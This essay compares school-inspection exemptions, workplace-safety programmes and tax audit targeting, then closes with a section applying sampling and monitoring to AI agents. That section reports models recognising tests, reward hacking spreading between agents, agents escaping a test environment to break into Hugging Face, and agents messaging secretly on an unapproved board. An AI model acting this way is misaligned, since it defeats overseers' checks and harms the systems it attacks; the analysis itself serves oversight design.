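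One possible reason is that the risk assessment and the inspections measured different things. The assessment relied partly on performance data, whereas Ofsted's 2019 inspection framework puts more emphasis on the curriculum. A school can keep its test results high while neglecting subjects that aren't tested, so it may look low-risk in the data when its curriculum is weak. Schools can also influence both measures by preparing pupils for tests and themselves for inspectors.

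### Did the exemption make schools worse?

Amanda Spielman, then Ofsted's chief inspector, said the results "show that removing a school from scrutiny does not make it better", according to Whittaker's *Four in five ‘outstanding’ schools lose top Ofsted grade*. She added that many schools had missed the constructive challenge of regular inspection. In the first remark she rejects only the hope that freedom would raise standards, but the second suggests that the exemption did harm. Testing either claim would require knowing how the same schools would have done with regular inspections.

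At least four explanations could account for a lost grade.

| Explanation | Was the school outstanding at first? | Did it get worse? | Would routine inspection have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline without scrutiny | Yes | Yes | It would have prevented some of the decline |
| A grade out of date | Yes | Yes | It would have revealed the decline sooner |
| A higher standard | Yes, by the old standard | No | It would have applied the new standard sooner |
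| Imitation at the original inspection | No | Not necessarily | It might have exposed the school sooner |

Ofsted's finding that 17% of the schools were still outstanding does not show how much of the fall came from schools getting worse and how much from the new framework. If every outstanding school had a 13% chance each year of slipping below the standard, and none recovered, about 16% would still be outstanding after 13 years. If the new framework alone would have removed the grade from half of the schools, an 8% yearly chance of slipping would be enough to leave 17%. In either case, the figures don't show whether regular inspections would have lowered the yearly chance.

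There is good evidence that a higher standard played some part. When the exemption ended, Ofsted had not inspected 82% of exempt schools under either of its two most recent frameworks. In 2021/22 only 18% of the 371 schools were outstanding for quality of education, which covers the curriculum, compared with 34% for behaviour and attitudes. This gap is consistent with inspectors judging the curriculum more strictly, although Ofsted points out that its graded inspections generally show a similar pattern.

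Ofsted also made ungraded visits to 130 exempt schools, most of which had earned the top grade after September 2015. Inspectors had concerns about 59% of them. Most of the 130 had gone less than seven years without inspection, so a school could evidently fall short of the new standard in less than 13 years. However, a concern is not the same as a lost grade, and these schools had been exempt too.

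A stricter framework might move an unchanged school from outstanding to good, but it is a less convincing explanation for falls of two or three grades. A fall to inadequate suggests a more serious problem. Among primary schools, 21% of the previously exempt group were in the bottom two grades, compared with 10% of all primaries at their latest inspection. Among secondary schools, the shares were almost equal, at 21% and 20%. These comparisons can't settle much because the other schools' grades came from various years and frameworks.

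Exam results provide a partial check on the inspectors' judgements. FFT Education Datalab compared the new grades of previously outstanding secondary schools with how much progress their pupils had made. Progress scores differed clearly between schools now rated inadequate and those still rated outstanding, but overlapped a lot between schools rated good and those rated as requiring improvement. The new grades therefore reflected some real differences between schools, but results from a single year can't show when those differences arose.

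Some of the decline may have happened before the exemption began. The 371 schools' last graded inspection was typically in about 2008, three or four years before the exemption started. According to Schools Week's *Outstanding schools not inspected for 15 years downgraded in first Ofsted reports*, the inspection reports themselves warned that changes could have happened at any point since the last visit. Many schools had changed head teacher, and many had left local authority control to become academies. Becoming an academy didn't obviously do harm, since 24% of the primary academies stayed outstanding, compared with 9% of other primaries.

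As for imitation, one chief executive of a group of schools told Whittaker, in *More ‘outstanding’ schools keep top Ofsted grade, but why?*, that inspection was a game and that outstanding schools had shown they could play it. About a fifth of the exempt schools had last been graded in unusually light inspections between 2006 and 2009, which may have made the top grade easier to get. Luck would be hard to distinguish from imitation, because a school inspected on an unusually good day will probably also do worse next time.

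But most of the 371 schools earned their grade years before the exemption existed, so they could hardly have imitated excellence to win it, though they might have done so to attract parents. The 1,500 schools that became outstanding during the exemption had it as an extra incentive. In the theory of trial periods, a permanent reward of this kind gives an opportunist little reason to keep behaving well.

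### Why more schools kept the grade later

The results improved a great deal over the next two years. The table combines the 2021/22 figures with those from Ofsted's *Main findings* for August 2023 and December 2023, and Whittaker's figure for the whole of the last year.

| Year of graded inspection | Stayed outstanding | Fell to the bottom two grades |
|---|---|---|
| 2021/22 | 17% | 21% |
| 2022/23 | 20% | 13% |
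| 2023/24, up to December | 36% | 5% |
| 2023/24, whole year | 40% | – |

The age of the grades probably explains part of the trend. Ofsted first visited the schools that had waited longest, so the schools it reached later tended to have more recent grades. That order is also a good reason not to treat the first year's 17% as an estimate for all exempt schools.

However, the jump from 20% to 36% looks too abrupt to come only from a gradual fall in waiting times. Ofsted told Whittaker that there was no clear reason for the increase, but that its 2023 events to explain the framework to outstanding schools might have contributed. A head of one group of schools blamed the poor early results on inspectors who made no allowance for the pandemic. Others suspected that inspectors had become reluctant to downgrade schools after the death of Ruth Perry, a head teacher. A coroner had ruled that an inspection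 contributed to her death.

If schools had learned what inspectors wanted, or inspectors had become more lenient, the share of schools keeping the grade would have risen even if none taught better. The grade is therefore an unreliable measure of how much schools changed, even though it was the basis for their exemption.

The evidence shows that a top grade was a poor guide to a school's grade more than a decade later, and that risk assessments did not catch all the schools that fell far short. It also makes it unlikely that the early group had faked excellence to get the exemption. It can't separate decline caused by the exemption from decline that would have happened anyway, or show how much of the loss came from the higher standard.

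If Ofsted had inspected a random 5% of exempt schools each year, it could have seen whether the share that merited the outstanding grade was falling gradually or fell suddenly when the framework changed. This would have added about 190 visits a year at first. Special schools and state nursery schools were never exempt, so researchers could also compare how long the outstanding ones kept their grade over the same period with how long exempt schools did. They differ from ordinary schools in many ways, though, so the comparison would be suggestive at best.

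### American workplaces with good safety records

Since 1982, OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, has run Voluntary Protection Programs for worksites with exemplary safety systems. Members are exempt from programmed inspections, which OSHA plans in advance. Barab (2012) testified to Congress on OSHA's behalf that the agency would still inspect a member after a death, three hospitalisations or a formal complaint from employees.

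This exemption is harder to earn than the English one, and OSHA can withdraw it. A worksite applies, and a team of experts visits before OSHA admits it. OSHA is then supposed to return every one to five years, depending on the type and length of membership. Between visits, it relies mainly on members' self-assessments, which are still annual according to OSHA's *Voluntary Protection Programs*.

An early official review, GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2004), looked at four OSHA programmes, including this one. It reported fewer injuries and better relations with the agency at the nine worksites GAO visited. But much of the evidence was anecdotal, and GAO concluded that OSHA lacked the data to judge how well the programmes worked. It recommended finding ways to evaluate them before expanding them further. OSHA was then planning to increase the number of exempt sites from 1,000 to 8,000.

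GAO reviewed the exemption programme again in 2009 and found that OSHA's controls could not ensure that only qualified worksites took part. The U.S. Department of Labor announced that OSHA would address the problems, but the department's Office of Inspector General's *Voluntary Protection Program* (2013) found that some of the problems remained.

Of 1,834 members, 157 had injury rates above their industry's average. OSHA had cited another 79 for serious violations, after inspecting them because of accidents, complaints or referrals. The two groups together made up 13% of the members. Of the 79 cited, 55 stayed in the programme with no change in status.

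A member could keep its exemption for up to six years with an above-average injury rate. OSHA took three or four years to establish that the rate was high, then gave the site two more to reduce it. Some waiting makes sense because injury counts at small sites depend a lot on luck. If an industry averages 3 injuries per 100 workers a year, a site with 50 workers would average 1.5, so two injuries in a year would put it above average. But the Inspector General found no justification for waiting so long when membership was supposed to identify exemplary sites.

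OSHA replied that injury rates were only one of many factors it considered, and that the vast majority of members had exemplary systems. The figures are compatible with this, since 87% of members had neither an above-average injury rate nor a serious citation. But they don't show that the programme made anyone safer. OSHA accepts sites that already have low injury rates, so members would look safer than average even if membership had no effect.

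Employers also supply much of the information that decides whether they stay exempt. The Inspector General checked a hand-picked sample of 63 on-site evaluations and found that in 38 of them the injury rates differed by more than half from rates based on the employers' annual reports. The differences may have come from poor record-keeping rather than deceit, as OSHA's offices kept 11 unreconciled databases and disagreed on how many members the programme had. Still, an employer that wanted to hide injuries could have done so more easily when conflicting figures for the same site went unquestioned.

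The scheduled evaluations were the only routine outside check, and OSHA was often late with them. Even after corrections to its records, 127 evaluations were at least six months overdue. A site can also prepare for a scheduled visit in a way it can't for a random one. Inspections after an accident or complaint are no substitute, because a hazard may go unnoticed until it injures somebody.

The programme still has support in Congress. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H. R. 2844* (2025) would authorise it in law, and a committee sent the bill to the full House in March 2026.

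### Italy's reliability scores

Italy scores self-employed people and small businesses on how reliable their tax returns look. The scores replaced the Sector Studies scheme, whose audit thresholds depended on each business's predicted revenue. According to the trade publication RegFollower, those with higher scores get simpler administration, faster VAT refunds, and fewer or shorter audits.

The tax agency's current rules (Agenzia delle Entrate, 2026) set the main thresholds at 8 and 9. A taxpayer who averages at least 9 over two years can, for example, use up to €70,000 a year of certain VAT credits without having a professional certify the claim. A taxpayer who scores between 8 and 9 is also exempt from some certification.

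Taxpayers can influence this score more easily than a school can influence its grade, because it depends on figures they report themselves. A high score doesn't end all checks, however. QuiFinanza's *Fisco, nuovi controlli al via* (2026) describes a new round of automated checks on taxpayers covered by the scores, in which the agency compares different databases and lets people correct anomalies without paying the full penalty. These checks can reach many more people than audits can, but they can't find income that left no trace in any database. It is unclear whether high scorers also face random audits.

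The agency also uses the scores to choose whom to audit. The trade publication Sistema Ratio complains that a system intended to reward good taxpayers is increasingly used as a starting point for auditing people who score below 8 and whose profits look abnormal. Taxpayers may therefore see the scores as a threat.

There seems to be no official evaluation of whether the scores improve compliance. The European Commission's *Mind the Gap Report* (2025) estimates that self-employed Italians failed to pay 59.8% of the income tax they owed in 2022, slightly down from 60.9% in 2021. These figures are too broad to isolate the effect of the scores, but they show how costly it could be to exempt the wrong people.

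The best evidence comes from a reform of the Sector Studies. From 2011, the government introduced a "reward regime", one business sector at a time. Businesses that reported at least their predicted revenue, and whose accounts passed several other tests, became exempt from additional kinds of audit. The tax agency also had one year less to audit them. At the same time, the government encouraged closer enforcement against everyone else.

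In the 2024 version of *Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance*, Di Gregorio, Paradisi and Sartori compared sectors that had entered the regime with sectors that hadn't yet. Businesses that had been reporting more than their predicted revenue lowered their reports towards it, as one would expect of opportunists who had learned how much they needed to report, while businesses that had been reporting less raised theirs. Overall, reported profits rose by an average of 16.2% over six years.

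An invented example shows how both could happen. Suppose 100 businesses each have a predicted revenue of €100,000. Thirty of them cut their reports from €110,000 to €104,000, and the other 70 raise theirs from €80,000 to €90,000. The first group reports €180,000 less in total and the second €700,000 more, so the average report rises by €5,200 even though the 30 businesses that earned the exemption become less compliant.

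The study can't show how much of the gain came from the exemption, because the threat of closer enforcement was introduced at the same time. It also included only businesses that had filed continuously for ten years, which favoured larger ones with better records. But the Italian reward had one advantage over the English exemption, which was that a business had to earn it again with each year's return. A school could earn its exemption once and keep it for all eight years of the policy.

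### Did anyone respond to being trusted?

None of these programmes has properly tested whether exempt organisations became more motivated. This is a serious gap because the English policy assumed that good schools would do well with less intervention. Teachers who reciprocate trust might have worked harder once their schools were exempt. Ofsted's review reports grades, which can't show whether teachers felt trusted or whether any extra effort made up for the loss of outside criticism.

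Managers and employees at American worksites told GAO that relations with OSHA had improved. But these employers had volunteered to cooperate with OSHA, and GAO didn't compare them with similar employers that had not. The Italian study measured reported revenue and profits, which its model explains by the risk of an audit. Businesses that reported more might have done so because they appreciated the reward or because they feared being audited.

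An exemption could also be worthwhile because it spares staff at good schools the great strain that inspections can cause, even if their teaching stays the same. To weigh this benefit against the risk of missing a bad school, the government would need to know how much strain the exemption removed. Some heads may have worried more as the years passed and the next inspection became harder to predict.

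England could have answered most of these questions by exempting half of its 3,900 outstanding schools by lottery in 2012 and continuing to inspect the rest. After several years, Ofsted could have inspected both halves under the same framework, without telling the inspectors which schools had been exempt. Outdated grades, the higher standard and imitation at the original inspection would have affected both halves about equally, so any difference between them would have been the effect of the exemption. Surveys of teachers in both halves could have shown whether those in exempt schools felt more trusted and worked harder as a result.

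## Is being singled out more demotivating than a rule that applies to everyone?

Being singled out probably demotivates people more than a general rule does, judging by a few small laboratory experiments. But targeting can still reduce goodwill less overall, because a reasonably accurate risk score selects only some trustworthy people, while a general rule affects them all. Targeting is much harder to defend when the burden falls disproportionately on one group, as it did on Black taxpayers in the United States and families without Dutch nationality in the Netherlands.

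### What an honest person can infer from an audit

Suppose an honest café owner receives an audit letter. She learns that the tax office found her return suspicious if it selects audits by risk score, but not if it audits everyone or chooses by lottery.

In the earlier example of 1,000 returns, 10% of filers were cheating, but among the 50 with the highest scores, half were. If the office picks a café owner at random, she can assume it sees a 10% chance that she is cheating. If it picks her by score, she can assume 50%. A more accurate score makes this implied accusation stronger, although fewer honest people receive it.

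The reply in favour of targeting is that it affects far fewer honest filers. Auditing everyone would reach all 900 of them, while auditing the 50 filers with the highest scores would reach only 25. Even if each of those 25 resented the audit ten times as much as someone audited under a universal rule, the total resentment would be less than a third as large.

The reply is much weaker when targeting is compared with random audits. Fifty random audits reach only 45 honest people, so targeting loses more goodwill in total if honest people mind being singled out more than 1.8 times as much as being audited at random.

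### Who sets the minimum, and whom it binds

Falk and Kosfeld's agents gave more when the rules of the game fixed the minimum than when a principal chose it, so they must have been reacting partly to the principal's decision. The experiment by Burdin and colleagues supports this idea less, since it made little difference whether the principal or a third party imposed the minimum. But agents may resent a third party's decision too.

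Both experiments changed who imposed the control. A risk score raises a further problem, because it singles out one taxpayer for an audit and not their neighbour, even if a formula makes the choice and nobody at the office has an opinion of the taxpayer.

Schnedler and Vadovic (2007), in *Legitimacy of Control*, came closer to this problem by varying whom the control covered. They repeated Falk and Kosfeld's game with a minimum of 10 points and added two variants. In one, a computer had a 50% chance of replacing the agent and would give as little as it could. The principal had to decide whether to impose the minimum without knowing whether it would bind the person or the computer. In the other, the principal started with 20 points and the agent could take all of them, but would gain only 10 by doing so. Control therefore protected the principal's property, while the possible payoffs were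 the same as in the original game.

| | Minimum binds the agent alone | Minimum may bind a computer instead | Minimum protects the principal's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents who gave less under control | 37% | 9% | 11% |
| Average hidden cost to the principal | 6.9 points | 2.1 points | None |
| Principals who imposed the minimum | 23 of 33 | 32 of 33 | 32 of 36 |

Far fewer agents gave less under control when it wasn't aimed at them alone. A lack of points to withdraw doesn't explain this. In the computer variant, a third of agents, or about 11 people, gave more than 10 points when left free, and only about three of them gave less under control. The property variant showed no hidden cost, but this is weaker evidence because it depends on one agent who gave everything under control and nothing when free. Without that agent there was some hidden cost, though it was still significantly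 lower than in the original game.

Schnedler and Vadovic explain these results with guilt. An agent loses one point for each point they give, but feels guilty if they give less than they think the principal expects. If the guilt outweighs the loss, the agent gives exactly what they think the principal expects. An agent who believes a trusting principal expects 30 points and a controlling one expects 10 will give 30 when free and 10 under control. If the principal has an obvious reason, such as the computer, to impose the minimum on anyone, the agent has no reason to think the principal expects less of them.

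By the same reasoning, an honest taxpayer who learns that the office expects them to cheat may feel less guilty about cheating. A universal rule wouldn't make them think the office expects less of them, unless they took it as a sign that most people cheat.

### Rules that bind both sides

In *Finding the Cost of Control* (Kessler and Leider, 2013), 464 people played a similar game for 20 rounds with a minimum of only 4 points. Before each round, the two players could promise that whichever of them became the agent would give 40 points, leaving both with 80. The table shows how gifts changed with the minimum in pairs that made this promise.

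| Whom the minimum could bind | Who decided | Change in average gift |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | The principal | −5.2 |
| One particular player, if they became the agent | The other player, before the draw for roles | −9.1 |
| Whichever player became the agent | One player, before the draw for roles | −2.3 |
| Whichever player became the agent | Both players had to agree | +2.4 |

A minimum that could bind only one of the players still reduced gifts, even when a player decided on it before anyone knew the roles. The fall was smaller, and not statistically significant, when the minimum might also bind the player who imposed it. Kessler and Leider's evidence is weaker than their conclusion that a mutual minimum eliminates the harm. Comparing each person's gifts with and without the minimum, they estimated a fall of 2.9 points under the principal's minimum and 2.3 under the mutual one, but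 the second estimate was very imprecise.

The increase under mutual consent is also hard to interpret. It is the difference between agents whose partner had asked for the minimum and agents whose partner had not. Some agents in the second group had wanted the minimum themselves and seem to have punished their partner for refusing it. When neither player asked for a minimum, the average gift was 27 points, compared with 22 when the agent's partner had asked for one. People who don't ask for a minimum may be more generous to begin with, so these averages don't show whether consent makes people more or less generous than they would be if nobody asked for a minimum.

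The people most inclined to trust others reacted most strongly when a principal didn't trust them. Those who had seldom imposed the minimum on others cut their gifts by 4.5 points when the principal imposed it on them, while those who had often imposed it hardly changed theirs.

### Weighing fewer people against stronger feelings

Schnedler and Vadovic's figures allow a rough comparison. Control reduced goodwill by 6.9 points when it was aimed at the agent alone and by 2.1 when it wasn't, so singling people out reduced it about 3.3 times as much. If that ratio held elsewhere, targeting would lose less goodwill than a universal restriction as long as it wrongly flagged fewer than 30% of trustworthy people. The better of the two signals in the earlier calculations flags 20% of reciprocators, so targeting based on it would lose less goodwill. The worse one flags 30%, at which point targeting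 and a universal restriction would lose about the same amount.

Targeted audits would lose more goodwill than random audits (3.3 versus 1.8). But in the tax office example, they would catch 25 opportunists instead of 5, so the office might reasonably accept the loss.

The ratio comes from only 66 pairs of people, most of them students, and a computer that always gives the minimum is a poor substitute for the general public. No one seems to have run the experiment that would settle the question. In that experiment, a formula would flag some agents for control based on their behavior in an earlier game. Experimenters would then compare how trustworthy agents react to the same minimum when the formula flags them, when a lottery picks them, and when everyone is subject to it.

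### Wrong findings may hurt more than selection

An honest person may care less about why they were chosen for an audit than about whether the result is correct. Lancee, Rossel and Kasper (2023), in *When the agency wants too much*, tested this with a representative UK sample of 501 people. Participants declared an income in each of 18 rounds and faced a 40% chance of a random audit. Some audits overestimated their income by 10% or 50%, so they paid fines for hiding money they had never received.

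Compliance in the next round was 1.5 percentage points lower after an accurate audit than after no audit, and 6.5 points lower after an audit that produced an overestimate. Lancee and colleagues describe the gap between the two kinds of audit as about 7 points, but the difference between these estimates is 5. Since a lottery chose everyone who was audited, the extra drop after an overestimate can't be due to being singled out.

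The most compliant third of participants, who declared 97% of their income on average, hardly reacted to either kind of audit. This doesn't rule out retaliation by people who began honestly, because Lancee and colleagues sorted participants by their compliance over the whole experiment. Anyone who began honestly and then retaliated would probably have dropped out of the top third.

People also declared about 3 points more in rounds where they knew an audit might overestimate their income. An office that looked only at total compliance could conclude that unfair audits were working and miss the fall in compliance among the people it had wronged.

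These results matter for targeting because a risk score can influence what an examiner concludes as well as which returns are selected. An examiner who knows that a return was rated high-risk may be quicker to treat a missing receipt as fraud.

### Black taxpayers and the Earned Income Tax Credit

Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) found in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. They studied about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for the 2014 tax year. The IRS doesn't record race, so they estimated it from people's names and neighbourhoods. A disparity like this makes it harder for a flagged person to put the audit down to bad luck than if a score's mistakes fell evenly across the population.

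Much of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports low-income workers. The IRS audited about 3.0% of Black claimants and 1.0% of other claimants. It chose which of these returns to audit through a largely automated process that didn't use race.

The main cause was that the IRS's primary EITC audit programme targeted people who had claimed too much in credits, rather than those who had underpaid the most tax overall. Credits depend heavily on children, and families whose parents aren't married can make mistakes with the rules. For example, someone who lives with a partner and helps support the partner's child may not be allowed to claim that child. Random audits found wrongly claimed dependents on about 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of others'. By contrast, the claimants who hid the most business income were disproportionately not Black.

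Elzayn and colleagues used the random audits to simulate other ways of choosing the same number of EITC claimants.

| How the IRS chooses claimants to audit | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest true overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted underpayment of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |
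| Largest true underpayment of any kind | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The gap would reverse if the goal were to find total underpayment instead of overclaimed credits. Prediction errors also contribute to the gap, which is wider when a model predicts the overclaims than when the true amounts are known. This may be because the birth records the IRS uses to check claims lack the father's details more often for children on Black taxpayers' returns.

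Even among claimants who had underpaid nothing, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at a higher rate. An honest Black claimant who felt that the IRS treated people like them with more suspicion would have been right about the audit rates, even though no official had selected them for audit by race.

The alternative would find more unpaid tax but cost more per audit. Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. With a fixed staff, the agency would probably have to audit fewer claimants.

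The study did not measure whether the audits made anyone less willing to comply. Most of the gap came from audits by post, which Beer and colleagues found sometimes reduce later compliance. The IRS also usually withholds a low-income claimant's refund during an audit, and Elzayn and colleagues warn that the experience can discourage people from claiming benefits they are entitled to. An agency that saw fewer wrong claims the following year might think people had become more honest, when some had given up a lawful claim.

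Werfel (2023), writing to Congress as IRS commissioner, accepted the study's general findings. He promised to cut postal audits of the EITC and similar credits substantially. He also said the agency had changed how its risk score used information about where children live, and was piloting two other ways of selecting EITC returns. The Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee (2024), which advises the Treasury, noted that the IRS now picks the most productive cases as returns come in, instead of taking a fixed number from a pool that changes during the filing season.

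The IRS did reduce these audits, but nobody yet knows whether its new selection methods are fairer. TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) concluded that the IRS still needed to define its process for reducing the disparity. At the time, the IRS had developed and tested two new selection models but had no results from its efforts. According to FedScoop's *IRS’s AI system to flag returns for audit may include unintended bias*, GAO found no evidence that the IRS had comprehensively reviewed the rules and filters in its main selection system.

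### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

The Dutch case did far more damage to the people involved. The tax administration paid childcare benefit to parents in advance and used a self-learning risk model to decide which applications an official should check. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model had used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as a risk indicator, and that this was unlawful and discriminatory. It later fined the tax administration €2.75 million. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the officials who reviewed high-scoring applications were not told why the scores were high.

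A check could ruin a family because officials often demanded the whole year's benefit back over a small error, such as a missing document. Some parents were left owing tens of thousands of euros. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") that the authorities had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. As Lancee and colleagues note, the government resigned in 2021 after media reports that the tax authority had, over several years, wrongly accused thousands of families of dishonesty.

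The scandal can't show the effect of targeting alone, because choosing families by lottery and applying the same repayment rule would also have ruined people. But the risk model made some families much more likely to face that rule, and because it used nationality, honest applicants could do nothing to lower their score. Checking every application would probably have exposed the rule's harshness sooner, since it would have affected many more families with the means to complain.

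### Could an office make selection easier to accept?

One remedy is to explain why someone was selected. Schnedler and Vadovic's results suggest that people accept control more readily when they can see a reason for it that isn't about them. But their participants read the reason in the rules of the game and had no cause to doubt it, whereas a taxpayer may not believe a letter from the tax office. A detailed explanation would also help opportunists learn which signs to change. The office could give only a general reason, such as that returns with large cash sales often contain mistakes, but researchers don't seem to have tested whether this would reassure an honest person.

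A random floor makes a different explanation possible. If the office in the example audits the 40 highest-scoring returns and 10 others at random, it audits about 29 honest people, about 9 of them selected by chance alone. If every letter says that the office selects some returns by risk and others by lottery, an honest recipient can reasonably hope to be one of the 9. But the office can't tell those 9 that a lottery chose them, because the other 20 would then know that the score had flagged them.

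An office can avoid causing offence altogether if it checks returns against its own records and contacts only the people whose figures don't match, as the Norwegian tax administration largely did. This works only where the records are good. Another option is to get consent, for example by having a trade association agree to inspections of all its members. Kessler and Leider tested a simple form of consent in their experiment, with the mixed results described above.

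Apologising to people when an audit finds nothing would cost little, but there seems to be no good evidence on whether it restores their goodwill. The Dutch government apologised and offered wronged parents at least €30,000 each, but this doesn't settle the question, because many had already spent years in debt and there was no comparable group without compensation. A tax office could easily test the idea by sending an apology to a random half of the people its auditors clear, adding a small payment for some of them, and comparing everyone's later returns.

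Compensation would also make the office bear some of the cost of auditing honest people. Paying $200 to each of the 25 honest people among the 50 people with the highest scores would cost only $5,000. But the office would also pay any evaders its auditors failed to catch, and auditors might start looking for trivial errors to avoid paying.

In *Samurai Accountant*, the economists Kim Border and Joel Sobel (1987) modeled how an authority should audit people whose wealth it can't see. They showed that an efficient scheme gives a rebate to people whom an audit proves truthful, so honest people would rather be audited than not. The rebate is meant to deter lying with fewer audits, not to soothe anyone's feelings.

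In the earlier example, an opportunist with a high income saves $1,000 by reporting a low one and pays a $750 penalty if caught, so the office has to audit 57% of low reports to deter lying. Suppose the office now charges everyone who reports a low income an extra $400, and pays $900 to anyone whom an audit proves honest. If it audits four-ninths of low reports, or about 44%, an honest person with a low income pays $400 and gets $400 back on average. An opportunist who escapes an audit now saves only $600. One who is caught still ends up $750 worse off than if they had been honest, assuming the $400 counts towards the tax they owe. The average gain from lying, 5/9 × $600, equals the average loss, 4/9 × $750, so lying no longer pays.

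An honest person ends up $500 ahead if audited and $400 behind if not. The scheme therefore shifts the burden from the honest people the office audits to the honest people it doesn't. That may be acceptable to someone who cares only about averages, as the example assumes, but a low-income family may not have $400 to spare.

The scheme becomes absurd when audits are scarce. If the office could audit only 5% of low reports, it would have to charge everyone who filed one about $960 and pay about $19,200 to each honest person it audited. Experimenters have rewarded honest taxpayers in laboratory tax games, but rewarding honesty in general doesn't test whether a rebate would make up for being singled out. Someone who receives $900 after three months under suspicion might feel that the office had treated them fairly, or might see the money as payment for an insult.

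## What changes when the agents are AI systems?

A random sample of work reveals more about AI systems than about taxpayers, because many copies of one model may be working at once and how one copy behaves is evidence about the others. But a sample of ordinary size will almost certainly miss very rare misbehaviour, so people also need to check the actions that could do the most harm. Good test results are weaker evidence than they look, because some models recognise when they are being tested.

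An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks, such as writing and running software, with little supervision. Usually, an automated monitor that the developer trusts for this purpose gives the agent's work risk scores, and people examine the most suspicious work within a limited budget. These reviewers have the same problem as a tax office that receives 1,000 returns and can audit only 50.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that some of the monitors Anthropic runs on its Claude models rely on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic's interpretability team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

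### A thousand copies of one model

Taxpayers' types vary independently, so if an audit exposes one café owner as an evader, the tax office learns almost nothing about the owner of the café next door. A thousand copies of an AI model, however, share one disposition, because the same numbers, fixed in training, determine how each copy responds. Catching one copy faking a result is therefore evidence about the others.

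Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of its tasks, and people review 50 tasks at random and miss nothing. The chance that all 50 are clean is 0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times, or 36%, so the reviews have a 64% chance of revealing the problem. In general, if the model misbehaves at rate r and people review n tasks,

chance of a finding = 1 − (1 − r)^n

| Rate of misbehaviour | Chance that 50 random reviews find a case | Random reviews needed for a 95% chance |
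|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.5% | 29 |
| 2% | 64% | 149 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | about 30,000 |

In the tax example, 50 random audits caught 5 of the 100 opportunists, and the other 95 could continue. When the agents are copies of one AI model, a single finding can lead the developer to correct or withdraw every copy.

Real reviewers miss some bad cases. The US standards agency NIST had people confirm each case of cheating it reported from records of AI agents' tests, but it warns that it may have missed others. If reviewers recognise only half of the bad cases they read, a 2% rate looks like 1%, and the chance of finding any falls from 64% to about 40%.

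A mistake about the agents' disposition also does more harm when they all share it. If each of 1,000 taxpayers independently has a 10% chance of being an opportunist, the office can expect about 100 opportunists and can be practically certain that it won't face 1,000. If a new model has a 10% chance of being an opportunist, there is a 90% chance that none of its 1,000 copies is an opportunist and a 10% chance that all of them are.

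### Copies that influence each other

Copies of a model don't all behave identically, because they receive different instructions and see different things. They may also see each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The experiments used six models and 20,111 agents. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Cheating spread even when it was caught, as 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat.

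This affects how people should draw the sample. Suppose 1,000 copies work in 20 teams of 50, and cheating has spread to 22 members of one team and to no other copies. If people review one task from each of 50 copies chosen at random across all the teams, they have about a two-thirds chance of finding a cheat. If they pick one team at random and review all 50 of its members, the chance is 5%. When they find a cheat, they also need to remove it from any record that other agents can read.

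Communication between agents had serious consequences in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped the closed environment of a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the agents had been communicating and collaborating beforehand. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. A reviewer who assumed that the agents would go wrong independently would have badly underestimated the danger of a coordinated attack.

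### When is random review enough?

Suppose a model's copies complete 10,000 tasks a day and people review 50 of those tasks at random. Each instance of misbehaviour then has a 0.5% chance of being reviewed, so on average there will be 200 instances by the time reviewers find the first one, however often the model misbehaves. The rate of misbehaviour affects only how long this takes. If the model misbehaves in 2% of tasks, there are 200 instances a day and the first finding takes about a day. If it misbehaves in 1 in 10,000, there is one instance a day and the first finding takes about 200 days, by which time the developer may well have replaced the model.

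Random review alone is therefore enough if people can tolerate about 200 instances of the misbehavior. They can probably tolerate a model falsely claiming that many times to have run a check, since someone can run the check later, but they can't tolerate it deleting a company's customer records that often.

A monitor that rates how suspicious each task is can shorten the wait. If it places half of all bad tasks among the day's 50 most suspicious, reviewers who read those 50 will catch half of the bad tasks instead of one in 200. Targeting helps much more here than in the tax example, where it caught 25 opportunists instead of 5, because misbehaviour is much rarer and reviewers see a much smaller share of the work.

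But even a monitor this good would let through half of the deletions. When even one instance of a harm is too many, someone has to check every action that could cause it before the action takes effect, however harmless it looks and however well the model has behaved. Like the policy of auditing everyone who could have gained from a lie, this depends on what the agent could do, not on how suspicious it seems. If 20 of the 10,000 daily tasks could do irreversible harm, people could check all 20 in advance and still have 30 reviews left, say 20 for the cases the monitor rates most suspicious and 10 for a random sample. At a 2% rate of misbehaviour, 10 random reviews a day would take five days instead of one to reach the 64% chance of a finding, which seems an acceptable delay. If there were 2,000 dangerous tasks a day, the developer would have to restrict what the agents can do, because it could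 not afford enough reviewers to check them all.

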